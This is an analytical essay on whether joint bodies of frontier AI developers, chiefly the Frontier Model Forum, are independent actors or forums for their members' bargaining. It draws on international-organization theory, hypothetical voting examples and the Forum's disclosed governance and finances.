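# Shared self-governance bodies of AI developers: independent actors or forums for their members' bargaining?

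## What bodies have AI developers set up together, and why does their independence matter?

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models have also founded joint bodies, where they compare safety methods, draft recommendations and warn one another of threats. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six are frontier developers, meaning they build general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on another body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

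It can be hard to tell whose position an FMF recommendation represents. In March 2025, the FMF published a brief under its own name about tests of whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm. The brief sorts the information from such tests into what developers should tell the public, what they should disclose only within trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep private. However, the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) attributes the approach to "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". The tiers may therefore be the judgment of the FMF's staff, the most that its six rival members could agree on, or something that any member can now cite when it declines to publish a result. More than one of these can be true, and readers need to know how much each one applies to judge how far to trust the brief.

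The FMF says it has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. As of December 2025, its board had one representative from each of the six companies. Two other large firms, xAI and Nvidia, had no seat, but both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments of 29 September 2026. Although the Accord is an agreement rather than an organization, it overlaps with the FMF's work because its signatories undertake to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. On 3 December, the signatories met administration officials and set dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls, according to CNA's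 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Less is certain about SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the body would start without government oversight. Stan (2026) repeated this in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but noted that her outlet had not verified it. The table compares these arrangements with the AI Safety Fund, a grant fund that the FMF's founders and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023. The figures for the FMF's output come from its own list of *Publications*, which runs to 31 July 2026.

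| Arrangement | Year | Participants | Purpose | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Best practices, safety science, information sharing | 18 issue briefs, 5 technical reports, 5 comments to US agencies and officials, 1 testimony to Congress | FMF |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | The FMF's four founders and philanthropic donors | Grants for safety research | $4 million to 12 recipients, then over $5.2 million to 11 | FMF |
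| Meetings under the White House Accord | 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Standards and best practices for safety | Target dates for auditors and internal controls | Center for AI Safety; CNA |
| SAFA | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for tests before release, incident reports and outside auditors | None yet | Stan |

Frontier developers also take part in wider bodies. The founding announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, named two that the FMF hoped to support: the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with civil-society groups and academics, and MLCommons, which builds shared benchmarks. The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024, works on security practices, and the Agentic AI Foundation, formed in 2025, looks after open protocols for AI agents. All four include many organizations that don't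 build frontier models. Independence is most in question at the FMF and SAFA, where the companies writing the recommendations are also the ones affected by them.

### Actor, forum and resource

Political scientists have debated a similar question about bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund for decades. Hurd sorts the answers into three roles in *Choices and Methods in the Study of International Organizations*.

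As an *actor*, a body forms positions and acts on them in its own name. Hurd requires that others recognize the body as a participant and that its decisions have some effect on them. When the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the president of Sudan, some governments promised to carry it out and others promised to ignore it, but they all treated it as an event they had to respond to. Hurd also borrows a test from the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who asks whether a composite body can do things that its parts cannot do alone.

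The FMF meets the first condition at least some of the time. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, and the FMF published his statement as *The AI Security Landscape*. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google, one of the FMF's six members, as a witness at the same hearing. Congress therefore recognized the FMF by giving it a seat separate from Google's, but that does not prove Meserole held a view that Google did not.

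The grants are better evidence for the second condition. The Meridian Institute, which had run the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the FMF took over the fund. In November 2025 the FMF awarded the second round of grants, which gave money to eleven recipients outside its membership, regardless of who inside the FMF shaped the decision.

A body is a *forum* when its members use it to meet, bargain and exchange information. The organization itself may supply no more than a building, a calendar and some support staff. Hurd thinks even this matters, since regular meetings make side deals easier to reach. But he notes that assemblies open to every member tend to have either few powers or a very high bar for agreement. His extreme case is the International Whaling Commission, where a standing quarrel between three whaling states and everyone else leaves the organization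 little room to act on its own.

Much of the FMF's ordinary work fits this description. Its working group on AI and biology brings together internal and external experts every two months. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The companies are the parties to that agreement, and the FMF is where they carry it out.

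In the third role, *resource*, members and outsiders use a body for their own ends, drawing on its expertise, its money or the legitimacy of its name. Governments blame the International Monetary Fund for unpopular cuts that, Hurd suggests, they might have made anyway. A body can also restrict the use of its name. The UN Security Council protects the label "UN peacekeeping" almost like a trademark and sets conditions for countries that want to use it.

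FMF membership could work in the same way. The FMF asks applicants for a proven commitment to AI safety and security, according to its *Membership* page, so a company can present its admission as evidence of good conduct. Outsiders also use the FMF's products. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Regulators and academic researchers can now use the test, as can the companies' own safety teams.

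Hurd's main point is that every organization combines these roles and that people fight over how much of each it should have. During negotiations over the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted the court to be closer to a resource that the Security Council and others could use. Most states insisted on an actor that could open cases on its own initiative. The companies behind SAFA face a similar choice and have not yet set out what powers it would have.

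He also warns against reducing an organization to one role. John Bolton, the American diplomat, once maintained that the United Nations "does not exist" and that there are only states, which sometimes meet in its building. In response, Hurd points to the American effort to win the Security Council's approval for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The effort made sense only if other governments would react differently to an invasion approved by the Council than to one supported separately by the same states, and that difference is the Council's own contribution.

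The same argument applies to the FMF. Suppose a government agency gives more weight to a biosafety threshold under the FMF's name than it would to the same threshold in six separate company letters. The FMF has then added authority to the threshold, even if its staff wrote none of the text, though the agency may be wrong to grant that authority. Whether the position is also the FMF's own depends on its autonomy, the degree to which its decisions differ from what the members would have done without it.

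Companies can also reach a common public position without a visible joint body. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple, Oracle and Cloudflare issued near-identical messages urging organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* describes the signatories as a coalition, but each company posted under its own name. Apple, Oracle and Cloudflare are not on the FMF's list of members, so the FMF was not the obvious channel for the messages, and the episode is weak evidence that anyone bypassed it. It does show that one cannot infer a joint body's involvement from agreement among frontier developers alone.

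An organization's charter can make it look more independent than it is. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council may intervene wherever it finds a threat to peace, and no other institution supervises it, but it depends on members to volunteer troops. Hurd concludes that there are no general answers about how power divides between an organization and its members, and that any claim about autonomy has to rest on study of the particular organization.

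### From states to companies

Hurd wrote about organizations that states found by treaty, that have states as members, and that have a legal personality separate from those states. From these features he derives what he calls a paradox, that such an organization owes its powers and its existence to the same parties it is supposed to govern or influence. Nearly the same paradox applies to the FMF, because its member firms pay the fees that fund it and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

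Legal personality also applies to industry bodies, but it is weaker evidence of independence for them than for international organizations. The International Court of Justice had to affirm in 1949 that the United Nations was a legal person distinct from its members, whereas an American trade association gets the same status through routine paperwork. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, which reveals almost nothing about whether it can defy Google or Microsoft.

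More fundamentally, companies are subject to courts and legislatures that can overrule their agreements, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to in the first place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called on companies to "pace the frontier" of AI development together, but has conceded that doing so could breach antitrust law unless the US government grants a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Serving as a meeting place is the least controversial of Hurd's roles for an organization of states, but it may be the most dangerous for an organization of competitors, because antitrust plaintiffs look for bargains among rivals.

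A company also loses less by leaving than a state does. States can withdraw from treaties, and Hurd notes that they can revoke their consent at any time, but doing so usually damages their relations with neighbors they cannot move away from. A company that left the FMF would lose a board seat and its part in the exchange of information, but it would keep its models, its customers and its own access to governments. Because the FMF has only six members, each departure would also hurt it more than it would hurt a body of nearly two hundred states, and the staff presumably know this when they decide how hard to press any one member.

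The members also sell competing products. A developer that tells the others about a weakness in its model gives five rivals a selling point, and one that takes a costly precaution alone may lose business to them. Some of this is also true of states, which compete for investment and military advantage. But a government at least claims to represent the people its decisions affect, while a board made up of frontier model developers includes no one who represents the people those models might harm.

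### What depends on the answer

Whether the FMF is independent affects how much weight agencies should give its advice. It has filed five public comments with US agencies and officials since September 2024, including one on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on managing misuse of AI models. Suppose all six members file comments as well. The agency then has seven opinions if the FMF is an actor with expertise and judgment of its own, but only six, plus a record of where they overlap, if it is a forum. That record is useful because it shows what every large developer will tolerate. But it is poor evidence of what safety requires, and an agency that counted it as a seventh opinion would count the companies twice.

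A body's role also determines whether it could tell a member to stop. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His model, like SAFA's, is FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. The FMF's three mandates, which cover practices, research and information, give it nothing close to that power. A pure forum can halt a member only if that member consents, either at the time or by having accepted a procedure that binds everyone. To halt a member that objects and has not accepted such a procedure, a body needs outside authority, most plausibly from a government.

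Independence also affects who is to blame when a model causes harm. The White House Accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which fits a view of joint bodies as forums. Yet the FMF has also published a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, and it presents the threshold as an "emerging industry consensus". If a model stays below that threshold and still helps someone do serious harm, its developer will want to reply that it kept to the industry's standard. That defence is weak if the developer bargained over the standard and would have accepted nothing stricter, and stronger if the FMF's staff based the threshold on the evidence, against the wishes of some members. But then the FMF would also have to answer for the threshold.

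## How can a body run by its members have a position of its own?

The FMF can answer for its biosafety threshold only if the threshold is in some sense its own. It isn't obvious how it could be, because if the members who fund and oversee the FMF also approve every text, it publishes only what they were willing to publish. Most political scientists who study international organizations think a body run by its members can still have some independence, and so do the sociologists who study business associations. They disagree about whether that independence comes from the staff, from the procedures by which members decide together, or from the support of outsiders. A body with hardly any staff could therefore have no independence by the first account and a good deal by another.

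### Staff with a task and some leeway

The usual starting point is the principal-agent model, in which the members are principals who hand a task to an agent. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. The power to remove someone is not enough to make Congress the US president's principal. It can impeach him, but it is his principal only when it gives him a task, such as designing environmental regulations, and can later withdraw it. By the same test, an industry body's principals would be the companies that founded it, not a government that could shut it down, because the government never gave the body its authority.

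Principals can screen staff before hiring them, monitor their work and punish them for straying, but all of this takes money and attention, so principals stop short of perfect control and staff keep some leeway. Hawkins and colleagues count both the resources spent on control and the damage from disobedience as losses from delegating. Staff may use their leeway to do less work than the principals want, which is called shirking, or to move policy towards their own preferences, which is called slippage. A secretariat that avoided difficult subjects because they caused arguments would be shirking. Toughening a draft after the members had approved the outline would be slippage, at least in the eyes of the members who preferred the outline.

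Broad instructions don't guarantee much leeway. They can provide it, as when a military commander tells a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him, or a board tells its staff to "identify best practices" and lets them decide how. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could also choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues judge that they had little real freedom because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. A board of member companies could likewise give its staff a broad mandate and then limit their freedom by reviewing every draft.

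The main objection to the principal-agent model is that it works only if one knows beforehand what the staff want. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), point out that economists developed it for clients who hire lawyers and patients who visit doctors. A lawyer is in business before the client arrives and has interests of her own. An international organization often owes its existence to its principals, who also wrote its mission statement, so it is unclear where separate interests would come from. Scholars of American government, beginning with William Niskanen, assumed that officials want bigger budgets and more turf. That assumption fits badly with the many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe who opposed the expansion of their own organizations. And if one infers what the staff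 wanted from what they did, the model will fit any outcome.

*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes officials who help states design new organizations and who gain discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want. This casts some doubt on the conventional expectation that principals give less discretion to staff whose preferences differ from theirs. If the same holds for companies, wide discretion isn't evidence that staff and members agree. People who take jobs at an AI safety body may want more caution than the companies do, or they may be hoping for a later job at one of those companies. The model allows for either motive but can't be used to determine which one the staff have.

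### What the staff can choose: a bargaining example

A hypothetical example shows how much leeway staff can have without disobeying anyone. Four companies belong to a body that recommends how strict a precaution should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 5, 6 and 8. Each accepts a proposal only if it is closer to the company's preferred level than current practice is, and none of them bluffs.

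| Member's wish | Accepts, if practice is at 0 | Accepts, if practice is at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 0 and below 6 | Above 2 and below 4 |
| 5 | Above 0 and below 10 | Above 4 and below 6 |
| 6 | Above 0, up to 10 | Above 4 and below 8 |
| 8 | Above 0, up to 10 | Above 4, up to 10 |

With practice at 0, the company that wants 3 sets the limit. It prefers 5 to 0, since 5 is two points from its wish and 0 is three points away, but at 6 it is no better off than before. Under unanimity the body can therefore adopt anything between 0 and 6. If the staff write the proposal and the members can only take it or leave it, the staff choose the point within that range. Staff who would like 2 can have 2, and staff who would like 9 can get almost 6. Every member prefers either result to current practice, so nobody has grounds to say that the staff have defied the membership. (If members can amend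 the proposal, much of this power passes to whoever moves the last amendment.)

When practice is at 4, the same four companies cannot agree on anything. The one that wants 3 will accept only something looser, and the others will accept only something stricter, so the body recommends nothing, even though three of its four members want it to recommend more. If three votes out of four were enough, the body could adopt anything between 4 and 6, with the company that wants 5 setting the upper limit. With no change in their opinions, the staff's leeway therefore falls from six points to none when practice moves from 0 to 4, and rises to two under the three-vote rule.

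Under unanimity, the companies deadlock at every starting point from 3 to 8, because any change would move the body's position away from what at least one company wants. Such a body will most easily agree on precautions that hardly anyone takes yet, and it will have less to add as common practice approaches what the least demanding member wants. This assumes that the companies bargain over one subject at a time. The company that wants 3 might accept 5 in return for a concession on another subject, and the body would then publish a stricter standard than that company wanted, without any push from the staff.

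Now suppose that practice is at 0 and the body publishes a recommendation of 5. The body may have been an actor, whose staff believed in 5 and used their leeway to get it. Or it may have been a forum, where the company that wants 5 wrote the draft, the other three accepted it, and the staff only arranged the meeting. The published text would be the same in both cases. Even as a forum, the body would have helped the companies reach an agreement, since they might all have stayed at 0 without a place to meet, but the companies would have chosen the recommendation themselves.

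A recommendation of 5 would be much more informative if existing practice were at 4 and the rule were unanimity, because bargaining on that subject alone can't produce it. Either a member agreed in exchange for something on another subject, or the staff spoke without everyone's consent. A reader can learn much from a published position only by knowing what the companies were already doing, what each of them wanted and how they voted.

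### Authority from rules and expertise

Barnett and Finnemore's own explanation of where staff preferences come from draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people submit to rules and offices as earlier people had submitted to chiefs and traditions. When an official turns you down with "Sorry, those are the rules", the refusal gets its force from the rules, whoever the official is. Officials also have training and information that the politicians above them lack. Professional norms shape what officials want, and rules and expertise give them a standing that doesn't depend entirely on the members.

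Barnett and Finnemore's best example is probably the World Bank. It has had far more influence on development policy than its share of aid would suggest, which they attribute to its experts and its reputation for neutral, technical judgment. UN officials also work hard to show that they aren't the instrument of any great power. Barnett and Finnemore find it ironic that officials gain power by appearing not to exercise it.

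Much of this power lies in deciding how to classify things. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee strongly influences who counts as one, which matters enormously to the people concerned. The FMF's three disclosure tiers for biosafety tests do something similar on a much smaller scale. If a regulator adopted them, people would argue about which tier a result belongs in, and fewer would ask whether companies should have a private tier. Whoever drafted the tiers would have shaped that debate, even if all six companies had approved them.

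But the theory rests on cases with large, well-established staffs. Barnett and Finnemore wrote that they had found no detailed empirical study supporting the idea that international organizations are passive machinery, and they cited work on the European Union, the World Bank, UN peacekeeping and the refugee agency. This is a good argument that organizations can have agendas of their own, but a much weaker one that a small industry association would. World Bank economists could plausibly claim to know more about development than the ministries that borrowed from the Bank. In AI, the companies build the models, run the tests and employ many of the people who understand the results, so a joint secretariat depends heavily on what they choose to tell it.

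The secretariat could still gain one advantage over its members, which is information. Barnett and Finnemore observe that an organization that evens out what its members know about one another may end up knowing more than any of them. Staff who received confidential reports from six rival companies could spot a pattern that no single company could see. They would have this advantage only if the reports went through them, rather than directly from one company to another.

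Even where staff have this kind of authority, they may use it badly. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the same attachment to general rules that makes bureaucracies powerful can lead them to put the rules before the mission. For example, a standards secretariat might keep defending an outdated test because it has told several governments to rely on it, in which case the body would have a position of its own, but a bad one.

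### Independence without a strong staff

On both of these accounts, a body's independence comes from its staff, so a body with almost no staff can only be a meeting place. Gehring and Urbanski (2022) disagree in *Member-dominated international organizations as actors*. They argue that diplomats and scholars, who routinely speak of the UN Security Council as an actor, are right to do so even though its fifteen member states make all of its decisions.

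Gehring and Urbanski set two conditions for a body run by its members to act in its own right. First, the members must pool something, such as money or the right to regulate an activity, so that the body can use it by joint decision. This idea comes from the sociologist James Coleman. Once states have pooled aid money, a grant from the pool is distinct from the aid each state gives separately, even if every state has to approve the grant. Coordination alone doesn't meet this condition, because if members agree on a policy and each carries it out at home, only the members have acted. Second, the way the body decides must have some effect on what it decides. Gehring and Urbanski therefore credit the G7 summits with a minimal ability to act and the Security Council with an extensive one.

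By this standard the FMF looks mixed. The AI Safety Fund pools money, so its grants don't come from any one company. The information-sharing agreement is closer to coordination, because the companies do the sharing themselves. The FMF's recommendations are the hardest to classify. It publishes them in its own name, but none of its three mandates lets it bind a member, so it isn't clear that the companies have pooled anything beyond their reputations.

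Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, goes further into the second condition. Any actor needs beliefs about the world, goals, a way of deciding and an ability to act, and a body can do each of these more or less separately from its members. He describes four stages for beliefs:

1. The body's view is just the sum of what its members already think.
2. The members argue with one another, and some change their minds.
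3. A separate committee of experts works out the facts before the members negotiate.
4. The committee also takes evidence from people outside the membership.

Goals fall on a similar scale, from no common goals, through vague ones like those of the G20, to detailed criteria for a particular policy. As the criteria become more precise and the experts more separate, members are less able to press for their immediate interests. Gehring's examples include the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, where a clear goal and detailed findings from scientific committees heavily influenced what the member states decided.

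A body can rank high on one scale and low on another. The International Whaling Commission can form a view about whales but can't do much about them. Gehring credits it with an impressive apparatus for evaluating information, while Hurd uses it as his example of deadlock. The FMF's working group on AI and biology brings in outside experts, which would put it fairly high on Gehring's scale for beliefs if the FMF regularly acts on the group's conclusions. But the FMF's mandates are broad, so the companies have plenty of room to disagree about what the mandates require in a given case.

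A group has no mind apart from its members, so one can object that everything it does is really something they did. Gehring accepts that nothing can change in the group unless something changes among the members, but he denies that the group's decision can always be traced back to a particular set of individual wishes. Different majorities of states could have passed the same Security Council resolution, and it stays valid after some of the states that passed it have left the Council. This shows that a decision can outlast the membership that made it, but not yet that a body can hold a view its members reject.

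### A view that no member holds

To explain this, Gehring adapts an example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Three states will adopt a climate measure if it is both technically feasible and suited to the organization's goal. One state doubts only that it is feasible, another doubts only that it is suitable, and the third accepts both points. The measure fails a direct vote by two to one. But each point wins a majority, so a body that votes on the points separately will adopt the measure.

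One state still favours the measure in that version, but with a third condition, no member does. Suppose three AI companies have agreed to recommend a new test if it detects a real danger, if every developer can afford it, and if they can publish the results without helping anyone misuse a model.

| | Detects a real danger? | Affordable? | Safe to publish? | Recommend the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
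| Company A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Company C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by 3 to 0 |

Each condition passes by two votes to one. If the companies have committed to following the votes on the conditions, the body must recommend the test, although all three companies think it shouldn't. The staff have only counted votes. The result comes from the members' own judgments, combined in a way that none of them would have chosen for this test.

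Three companies that all oppose a recommendation will block it if they are free to hold another vote. The procedure matters only if they have committed in advance to follow it, or if abandoning it would harm them more than one unwelcome recommendation. Pettit argues that a lasting group sooner or later faces a question that its earlier judgments have settled. A body faces such a question when a model crosses a threshold that the body has published. The body can then apply the threshold or disown it in front of the agencies it had asked to take it seriously.

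A company can also vote strategically. Company A thinks the test is affordable, but if it expects the recommendation to pass, it can vote no on cost. That condition then fails by two to one, and so does the recommendation. Expert committees like those Gehring describes make this harder, especially if they settle the facts before anyone knows which product the answer will affect. The voting threshold also matters. If each condition needed unanimous support, all three would fail, and the body could never hold a view that any of its members rejected.

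Procedures can give a body real independence, but regular meetings alone are not enough. Gehring allows a minimum of independence wherever members deliberate and form a common belief, and almost any working group would meet that standard. He also considers only how a body works once it is operating, not how its members design it. This is a large omission for an association of companies, because companies that dislike what a procedure produces may be able to change the procedure at the next board meeting.

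### Members on one side, governments on the other

*The Organization of Business Interests* (Schmitter and Streeck, 1981) offers an explanation of why companies would leave such a procedure alone, or put up with staff who disagree with them. The explanation was designed for business associations, which are closer to the FMF than anything the United Nations runs. An association depends on its members' contributions, so it must give them enough to make membership worthwhile. It also wants access to government, so it must offer officials something too. Schmitter and Streeck call these pressures the logic of membership and the logic of influence.

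Members and governments tend to pull an association in different directions. Members usually want it to represent their immediate, particular interests, which favours small, narrow associations that follow their members' instructions. Governments would rather deal with a few associations that each speak for many firms and have already resolved those firms' disagreements. An association that can also hold its members to an agreement can offer governments something valuable in their compliance. Schmitter and Streeck say that an association devoted entirely to licensing and policing its members comes to look like a private government. At another extreme, an association that exists only for fellowship and the exchange of knowledge is just a club.

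On this account, an association's independence depends mostly on who else is willing to support it. It can make its members' dues legally enforceable, sell services, or find another sponsor, most likely the state. Outside support makes up for the goodwill it loses when it refuses its members something. Without such support, it has to stay close to what they want. But the sponsor may come to control the association, and Schmitter and Streeck think the "high art" of running one is to balance the sponsor's influence against the members'.

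The FMF has some outside support, from the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors and from the congressional subcommittee that heard its director. But testifying before Congress doesn't fund the FMF's staff, and money given for research grants doesn't obviously help them withstand a dispute with Google. If a government required developers to join a standards body, or gave legal weight to its findings, that body could risk offending its members in a way that a voluntary association can't.

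Schmitter and Streeck's paper is a plan for research, and its claims about the two logics are hypotheses. The two developed these hypotheses for Western European countries where organized employers bargained with trade unions and the state. In *Re-Thinking the Logics of Collective Action by Interest Associations*, Schmitter has since suggested that the relative importance of the logics has changed, mainly because of changes in capitalism and secondarily because of changes in democracy.

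A more serious difficulty is that the largest AI companies can talk to governments without help. Schmitter and Streeck recognize that firms can bypass an association, and they quote Friedrich Engels's remark of 1881 that capitalists "need in most cases no formal union" because there are so few of them and they meet all the time. Six AI developers fit that description fairly well. If they pay for a joint body anyway, they presumably get something from it that private conversations wouldn't give them, perhaps a counterpart that officials find more convenient than six separate lobbyists, or a name that sounds more disinterested than their own. In either case the companies have a reason to give the staff a little independence, since a body that never departed from its members' wishes would soon stop being useful to them.

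### What each role would lead one to expect

If an industry body does have a position of its own, it is most likely to have one on a new subject where practice lags behind what even the least demanding member would accept. It is least likely to have one where a company has a lot to lose and can easily leave. Departures can help distinguish an actor from a forum. In the bargaining example, with practice at 4 and a unanimity rule, the body adopts nothing. If the company that wants 3 leaves, the other three can immediately adopt anything between 4 and 6, but if the company that wants 8 leaves instead, the body still adopts nothing. A forum's decisions therefore depend heavily on which member leaves. An actor's position should survive most departures, and List and Pettit require a group agent to be able to outlast changes in its membership.

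Under a three-of-four rule, the company that wants 3 can't block a stricter standard by voting against it, but it may be able to do so by threatening to resign. In a body with very few members, such threats may weaken majority rule.

A body can also be silent when it has a position and its members aren't deadlocked. Hurd recalls that the UN Secretary-General had prepared a diplomatic solution for Cambodia in the early 1980s, but a few Southeast Asian states kept the UN out of the process. The plan became the basis of a peace agreement only in 1991, after the region's politics had changed. Powerful states didn't want to use the position the UN already had, and an industry body's members could likewise leave a finished draft unused.

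The table shows what to expect from a body that plays only one role. Real bodies mix roles, so one observation will often fit more than one row. The entries on exits are inferences from the bargaining example and from what makes a body's name valuable.

| Role | Statements | Silences | Staff | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Some go further than the least demanding member wants, and they stay consistent over time | The body lacks evidence or considers the subject outside its mission, and it still speaks on some questions that divide its members | They choose subjects, write proposals and defend them when a member objects | Positions mostly survive a departure, and a member may leave because it lost an argument |
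| Forum | They stay within what the voting rule allows members to agree on | Members disagree, and current practice already lies between their wishes | They arrange meetings, circulate drafts and record agreements | Positions shift towards the remaining members, especially if the one that leaves had been blocking agreement |
| Resource | They appear when members or outsiders need them, and those users cite them selectively | Nobody influential would gain from the body's involvement, even if it has a view | They supply expertise, money or a respected name for others to use | Members leave when the name is no longer worth the fee or they can get the same benefit elsewhere |

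## Who governs and pays for these bodies?

The best evidence of whether a joint body is an actor or a forum would be a record of who objected to a draft and who gave way, but companies rarely let outsiders see this. The body's written rules are easier to find. They determine its formal independence, meaning how much autonomy the rules allow it, regardless of how its staff use that autonomy in practice.

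In *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), the political scientists Haftel and Thompson identified design features that make an organization more independent, wrote rules for scoring them, and scored a set of regional integration arrangements, through which neighbouring states coordinate trade and other policies. According to Gehring, four of their six indicators concern agents such as a secretariat. The other two concern the member states' own meetings: whether they vote or need unanimity, and whether subordinate bodies can decide things without the most senior representatives.

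Five questions carry these ideas over to an industry association:

1. Who sits on the board? Directors from outside the membership can back the staff against a company.
2. How does the board vote? Under unanimity, every company has a veto.
3. Who hires and dismisses the executive director? A director who can lose the job by annoying one member will be careful with that member.
4. Where does the money come from? A body with several kinds of income can afford to lose one payer.
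5. What may the staff do without approval? If the board clears every text, the staff's opinions reach the public only when the board shares them or doesn't mind them.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, point out that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice from politicians or the industry it regulates. The same could easily be true of an association of AI developers. A board of company representatives may not interfere with a director it trusts, and a board of outsiders may defer to the companies because the companies understand the technology better.

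### A business league with one seat per company

The FMF is exempt from US income tax as a 501(c)(6) business league. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* define a business league as an association of people with a common business interest, which it exists to promote. It must improve conditions for a whole line of business, may not pass its earnings to private individuals, and must receive "meaningful membership support". These conditions don't prevent a business league from giving board seats to outsiders. But because it needs membership support, the FMF couldn't replace all its members' money with a philanthropist's or a government's and keep the same status.

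Business leagues file an annual return, Form 990, that covers governance as well as finances. The website Siviq republishes these returns, including the FMF's for its first year of operation, July 2023 to June 2024. The table combines that return with the FMF's annual report and its web pages on governance and membership. "Not public" means that the FMF does not state the rule in any of these sources.

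| Indicator | What the FMF has disclosed | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Each voting member appoints one director; six company representatives in December 2025 | Whether a company can recall its director at any time; whether the executive director still has a vote |
| Voting rule | Nothing | The majority required, the quorum and any vetoes |
| Executive director | Chris Meserole, since October 2023; the FMF used outside comparisons to set his salary | Who can dismiss him, by what vote and on what grounds |
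| Money | Membership fees, which brought in $2 million in the first year | Each company's fee, and what a company owes if it leaves |
| Staff powers | The FMF develops briefs and hosts working groups with its member firms | Which texts need approval, and from whom |

The FMF stated in the return that no governance decisions were reserved for its members. The companies therefore govern through their directors, and a company that loses a board vote can't reopen the question at a members' meeting. Asked about public access to its governing documents, the FMF replied that it had spent the year developing them, had added information to its website, and planned to do more. The FMF's governance page of September 2026 describes an executive director overseen by an "operating board" of member representatives, without describing how that board votes.

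The FMF is incorporated in Delaware, where a majority of the directors present at a meeting can normally act for the board unless the organization's own documents require more, as the FMF's may well do. In the earlier bargaining example, with practice at 4, the four companies could recommend a stricter precaution under a three-vote rule but nothing under unanimity. The FMF's voting rule is therefore probably the most important thing outsiders don't know about it.

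It is also unclear whether Meserole votes. The FMF counted five voting directors in its first return, which named four company representatives who were still in office and also marked Meserole as a director. (Jack Clark of Anthropic had left in October 2023, and the return lists nobody from Amazon or Meta, which joined in May 2024.) The fifth vote was therefore probably Meserole's.

Under majority rule, Meserole's vote on the five-vote board would have reduced the number of companies needed to pass a proposal he supported from three of the four to two. If he still had a vote alongside today's six companies, it would reduce the number from four to three. Under unanimity, his vote would only let him block proposals. The FMF's annual report lists only the six company representatives as board members, so he may have lost his vote since, or the FMF may have left him off the list.

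The FMF also reported that four of its five voting directors were "independent". On Form 990, this mainly means that the organization doesn't pay the director or have significant business dealings with them. The four are presumably the directors from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the fifth is Meserole, who draws a salary from the FMF. The figure therefore doesn't show that the board is independent of the AI companies.

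### What the directors do, and what they could not do

Four of the six board members in December 2025 had job titles in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and their counterparts at Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon a director from its cloud business. People in such posts know what their companies can accept and what governments want to hear. They are less likely to have run the tests the FMF writes about, which leaves the technical judgment to the staff and the companies' specialists in the working groups.

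In its first return, the FMF reported that each company director worked an average of one hour a week, compared with 40 for Meserole. One hour isn't enough to supervise an organization closely, and under the principal-agent model it should leave the staff considerable leeway. But a director with little time can still ask a colleague to read a draft, and the companies have other employees in the working groups who know what is coming. The figure may also be only a rough estimate, since a small organization might enter one hour for every unpaid director.

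Every FMF director must sign a conflict-of-interest policy each year. The FMF says certain people must also disclose financial interests and family relations that could create a conflict. The policy is normal and sensible, but it doesn't deal with the largest conflict, which is that every company director works for a firm that the recommendations affect. The usual remedy is for the conflicted director to leave the room, but if the FMF applied it to a brief on what developers should disclose, only Meserole would remain.

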